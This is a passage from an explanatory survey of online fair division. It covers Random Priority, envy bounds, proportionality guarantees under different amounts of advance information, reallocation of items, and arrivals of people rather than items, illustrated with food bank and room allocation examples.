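Online Random Priority gives the same probabilities as LIKE but a very different lottery. The agent first in the random order gets every item they want, so if two charities want all ten items, one always ends up with nothing. The result is always Pareto efficient ex post, because the other agents have nothing the first agent would accept in exchange for an item they value. Aleksandrov and Walsh proved that Online Random Priority is the only strategyproof rule that is efficient ex post and envy-free in expectation, again assuming that items go to agents who want them.

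A diagram caption in their survey mistakenly gives this last pair of properties, envy-freeness in expectation and ex post efficiency, as an example of an impossible combination. Online Random Priority has both, according to the survey's own table and the proofs in the 2019 paper. No rule, however, can combine envy-freeness in expectation with ex ante efficiency.

Offline RP can cause envy before the draw, but the online version does not, because its agents have no limit on how many items they take. In the offline worked example, A envied B because C competed for A's favourite and then did not compete for B's. Online, an agent who has already taken one item still competes for the next, so everyone who wants an item has the same chance of getting it.

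A rule with a fixed order of agents would be strategyproof, efficient before the draw, and efficient after it. Only this kind of rule has all three properties, but it is obviously unfair.

### Letting envy grow slowly

An organiser who handles thousands of donations may not mind a little envy. An agent's envy is how much more they value another agent's bundle than their own, assuming that every item is worth between 0 and 1. Envy *vanishes* if the largest envy, divided by the number of items, goes to zero as more items arrive.

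Benadè and others showed that simply giving each item to a random agent achieves this. Zeng and Psomas (2019), in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, report that the largest envy is then at most of order √(m log m / n). Better bounds depend on how the values arise. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, compare three cases:

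- An opponent sees each allocation before choosing the next item's values. The best possible bound is then of order √m, which is 100 for 10,000 items.
- The opponent has to fix all the values in advance. A randomised algorithm can then keep envy to order √(log m), or about 3 for 10,000 items, with high probability. Halpern and colleagues proved that almost no improvement on this is possible.
- Every value is an independent draw from the same distribution. Envy can then stay below a constant with high probability, however many items arrive.

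These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly envy grows but not how much envy a real food bank would have. The second case is closer to practice, since donors do not choose tomorrow's food based on who got today's.

The algorithm for the third case has two phases. The first phase gives each item to the agent who values it most, which is efficient but may create envy. The second phase, near the end, ignores the values and gives the remaining items to the agents whom the others envy least. It must be long enough to remove the earlier envy without creating new envy.

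#### The cost in efficiency

Zeng and Psomas proved that if an opponent can choose the values, even if the opponent must fix them in advance, no rule with vanishing envy can guarantee substantially more efficiency than giving each item to an agent chosen at random. With n agents, the random rule gives each agent on average 1/n of the total value they see in the items, so no allocation can multiply everyone's utility by more than n. For ten agents, every rule with vanishing envy has cases in which everyone could be almost ten times as well off. By contrast, when all the items are available at once and ten agents each get one, no assignment can make everyone three times as well off as they are under PS.

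The conflict disappears if the organiser knows the distribution of values and each new item is an independent draw from it. Zeng and Psomas treat the possible types of item as an offline problem, weighting each type by its probability. They find an efficient and fair division of the types, then use each agent's share of a type as the probability that the agent receives an item of that type when it arrives. The result is always Pareto efficient ex post. For each pair of agents, either removing one item eliminates any envy, or there is no envy with high probability.

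Suppose, for instance, that 100 items arrive and each is equally likely to have the values of item 1 or item 2 in the two-item example. The organiser can now give every item of the first type to agent 2 and every item of the second type to agent 1. Each agent's expected utility is 100, compared with 75 under LIKE. An agent will envy the other only if the other receives at least 67 items, and the chance that either agent envies the other is less than 1 in 1,000.

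Knowing future values makes the difference. With a single pair of items, the organiser had to protect agent 1 against the possibility that nothing else would come, but with a hundred pairs, agent 1 can give up an item now and reasonably expect a better one later.

Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, allow each item to have its own distribution and reduce how many agents the organiser has to ask. For each item, their algorithm samples a number of agents that grows only with the logarithm of m, and gives the item to the sampled agent who values it most. With enough items and agents, it achieves at least 90% of the highest total utility with high probability, and each agent values their own bundle at least 80% as much as anyone else's. The values must still be independent across agents, but in practice many charities are likely to want the same donations.

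### What it helps to know about the future

Often the organiser has no reliable distribution but still wants a guarantee for every possible sequence. PS-Lottery always achieves EF1 offline, but Neoh, Peters and Teh (2025) proved in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* that without information about future items, no deterministic rule can guarantee even a fixed fraction of EF1, however small. A fraction of 1/2 would mean that each agent values their own bundle at least half as much as any other bundle with one item removed.

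Wang and Wei (2025), in *Online Fair Allocations with Binary Valuations and Beyond*, give a short proof with three items. Item 1 is worth 1 to both agents, and agent 1, say, gets it. Item 2 is worth 100 to agent 1 and 0.01 to agent 2. If agent 1 got this too, agent 2 would have nothing, so it must go to agent 2. Item 3 is worth 100 to both. There are two possibilities:

- If agent 1 gets item 3, agent 2 has only 0.01. Removing item 3 from agent 1's bundle leaves item 1, which is worth 1 to agent 2.
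- If agent 2 gets item 3, agent 1 has only 1. Removing either item from agent 2's bundle leaves one that is worth 100 to agent 1.

The fraction is 1/100 in both cases, and more extreme values make it as small as we like. The proof needs three different values. If each of two agents has only two possible values for an item, Wang and Wei's method guarantees a fraction of 1/2, which is the best possible.

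#### A weaker standard

PROP1 (proportionality up to one item) is a weaker requirement. Each agent's items, plus one item they did not receive, must be worth at least 1/n of their value for all the items. Even this is difficult online. *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* (2025) showed that three natural greedy rules, including one that always helps the least satisfied agent, cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of PROP1.

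Neoh and Teh proved in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (September 2026) that no rule can do so against an opponent who reacts to the allocation. This holds even if the organiser knows the number of items and each agent may add any fixed number of missed items instead of one. In their proof, the opponent brings two agents steadily closer to the minimum that the rule is supposed to guarantee. The opponent then presents one final item that both want, and whoever misses it falls below the minimum.

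The guarantee can shrink slowly, however. Du and Sun (2026), in *Online Fair Division*, found a deterministic rule that guarantees a fraction of order 1/log(nm). They also proved that, with a fixed number of agents, no deterministic rule can guarantee more than order (log log m)/log m. This limit matters little for ordinary numbers of items, since for two agents the explicit bound falls below 1 only when there are more than 100 billion items.

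#### Four levels of information

A small amount of advance information helps a great deal:

| What the organiser knows about each agent | Guarantee | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A fraction of PROP1 of order 1/log(nm) | Any fixed fraction of PROP1 or EF1 |
| Their highest value for any one item | 19/30 of PROP1 | Full PROP1, or any fixed fraction of EF1 |
| Their total value for all the items | Full PROP1, and EF1 for two agents | Any fixed fraction of EF1 for three or more agents |
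| All their values, but not the order in which they occur | EFX for two agents | Any fixed fraction of EFX for three or more agents |

The 19/30 result comes from Neoh and Teh. Du and Sun independently obtained 1/2, and the best earlier result was 1/n. Knowing each agent's highest value is useful because PROP1 lets an agent count one missed item. The organiser can credit each agent with that value from the beginning, since they will either receive such an item or be able to count it. Every item an agent misses reduces this credit, and every item they receive adds to it. The algorithm gives each agent a penalty that rises steeply as their credit approaches zero, and it awards each item to minimise the total penalty.

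The guarantee improves when few agents want each item. If at most κ of the n agents want any one item, Neoh and Teh can guarantee a fraction of n/(n + κ), which is 0.8 for 20 charities when no more than five compete for each donation. Without this information, the guarantee for 20 charities is 0.63, and it falls to about 0.51 if the true highest values may be up to 20% below the predictions. Du and Sun's version has a fallback that guarantees a fraction of order 1/log(nm) even when the predictions are completely wrong.

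The last two rows of the table come from Neoh, Peters and Teh. Their method also matches the best known offline guarantees for an agent's *maximin share* when the organiser knows all the values but not their order. The maximin share is the most an agent could secure by dividing the items into n bundles and taking the worst one. The method guarantees slightly more than 75% of this share.

These algorithms use how much agents value each item, so they generally give agents a reason to misstate their values. LIKE gives them no such reason, and when the sequence of items is fixed in advance, it performs better than its worst case suggests. Neoh and Teh's bound implies that if there are 1,000 charities and at most eight want any given item, LIKE gives every charity full PROP1 with probability at least 99%. Giving each item to a random charity, whether or not it wants the item, has a much weaker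 guarantee. But it can produce less envy, because fewer of the items a charity wants go to any particular rival.

### Waiting, and changing earlier decisions

A food bank with a cold store might keep a day's donations until the evening and run PS on them. The charities' expected bundles would be envy-free each day, and therefore in total. But trades between days would still be impossible. If the two items in the main example arrived on different days, each agent would again expect 1.5. When only one item arrives each day, PS among the charities that want it is the same as LIKE.

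The organiser can also move items after giving them away, for example when university departments share expensive equipment. Aleksandrov and Walsh's survey reports results by He and others on how many moves it takes to maintain EF1 as items arrive. For two agents, the number of moves must grow in proportion to m if the organiser knows nothing about the future, but no moves are needed if the organiser knows all the values. For three or more agents, even an organiser who knows the future may need a number of moves proportional to m. Without that knowledge, the best rule they found needs at most on the order of m^1.5 moves.

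Repairing a single unfair allocation can be easier. *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (2026) shows that when two agents have identical values, repeatedly moving the most valuable item from the better bundle to the other reaches EF1 in the fewest possible moves. If one agent has items worth 6, 5 and 4 and the other has nothing, moving the 6 is enough. The bundles are then worth 9 and 6, and removing the 5 from the first leaves 4, which is less than 6.

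Even an allocator who knows every future item must choose when the allocation should be fair. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, consider two agents who will receive many small items worth 99 in total, followed by one item worth 100. Giving all the small items to one agent and the large one to the other leaves an envy of 1 at the end, but the second agent has nothing until then. Alternating the small items between the agents avoids nearly all the early envy but leaves an envy of 100 at the end.

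With 100 small items, the envy after each arrival adds up to about 5,000 under the first plan and 150 under the second. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the plan with the lowest total is NP-complete, even when all the agents have the same values.

### When people arrive instead of items

The comparison between PS and RP is different when all the items are available but the people arrive one at a time. Suppose students arrive at a college in uniformly random order, and each takes their favorite remaining room. The college is then running RP unmodified, and it doesn't need to know who is still to come or what they want.

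PS cannot work this way, because the first student's chances depend on everyone else's ranking. Suppose three students are to share rooms a, b and c, and the first to arrive likes a best. Under PS, that student gets a for certain if the other two have different favourites among b and c, but only with probability 1/3 if all three have the same ranking. The college would have to collect everyone's rankings before assigning the first room.

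RP is fair only if the order of arrival is random. If students who live nearby tend to arrive first, RP gives them priority. The college can avoid this by drawing the order in advance and giving each student an appointment. When both items and people arrive over time, as with donated organs and patients, RP cannot run unchanged either, because the best item for a patient may not have arrived yet.

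Random arrivals also give people chances that approach those under PS as the number of identical places of each kind grows. An organiser with thousands of places in a few large schools could therefore come close to the PS probabilities by serving people as they arrived, without collecting rankings.
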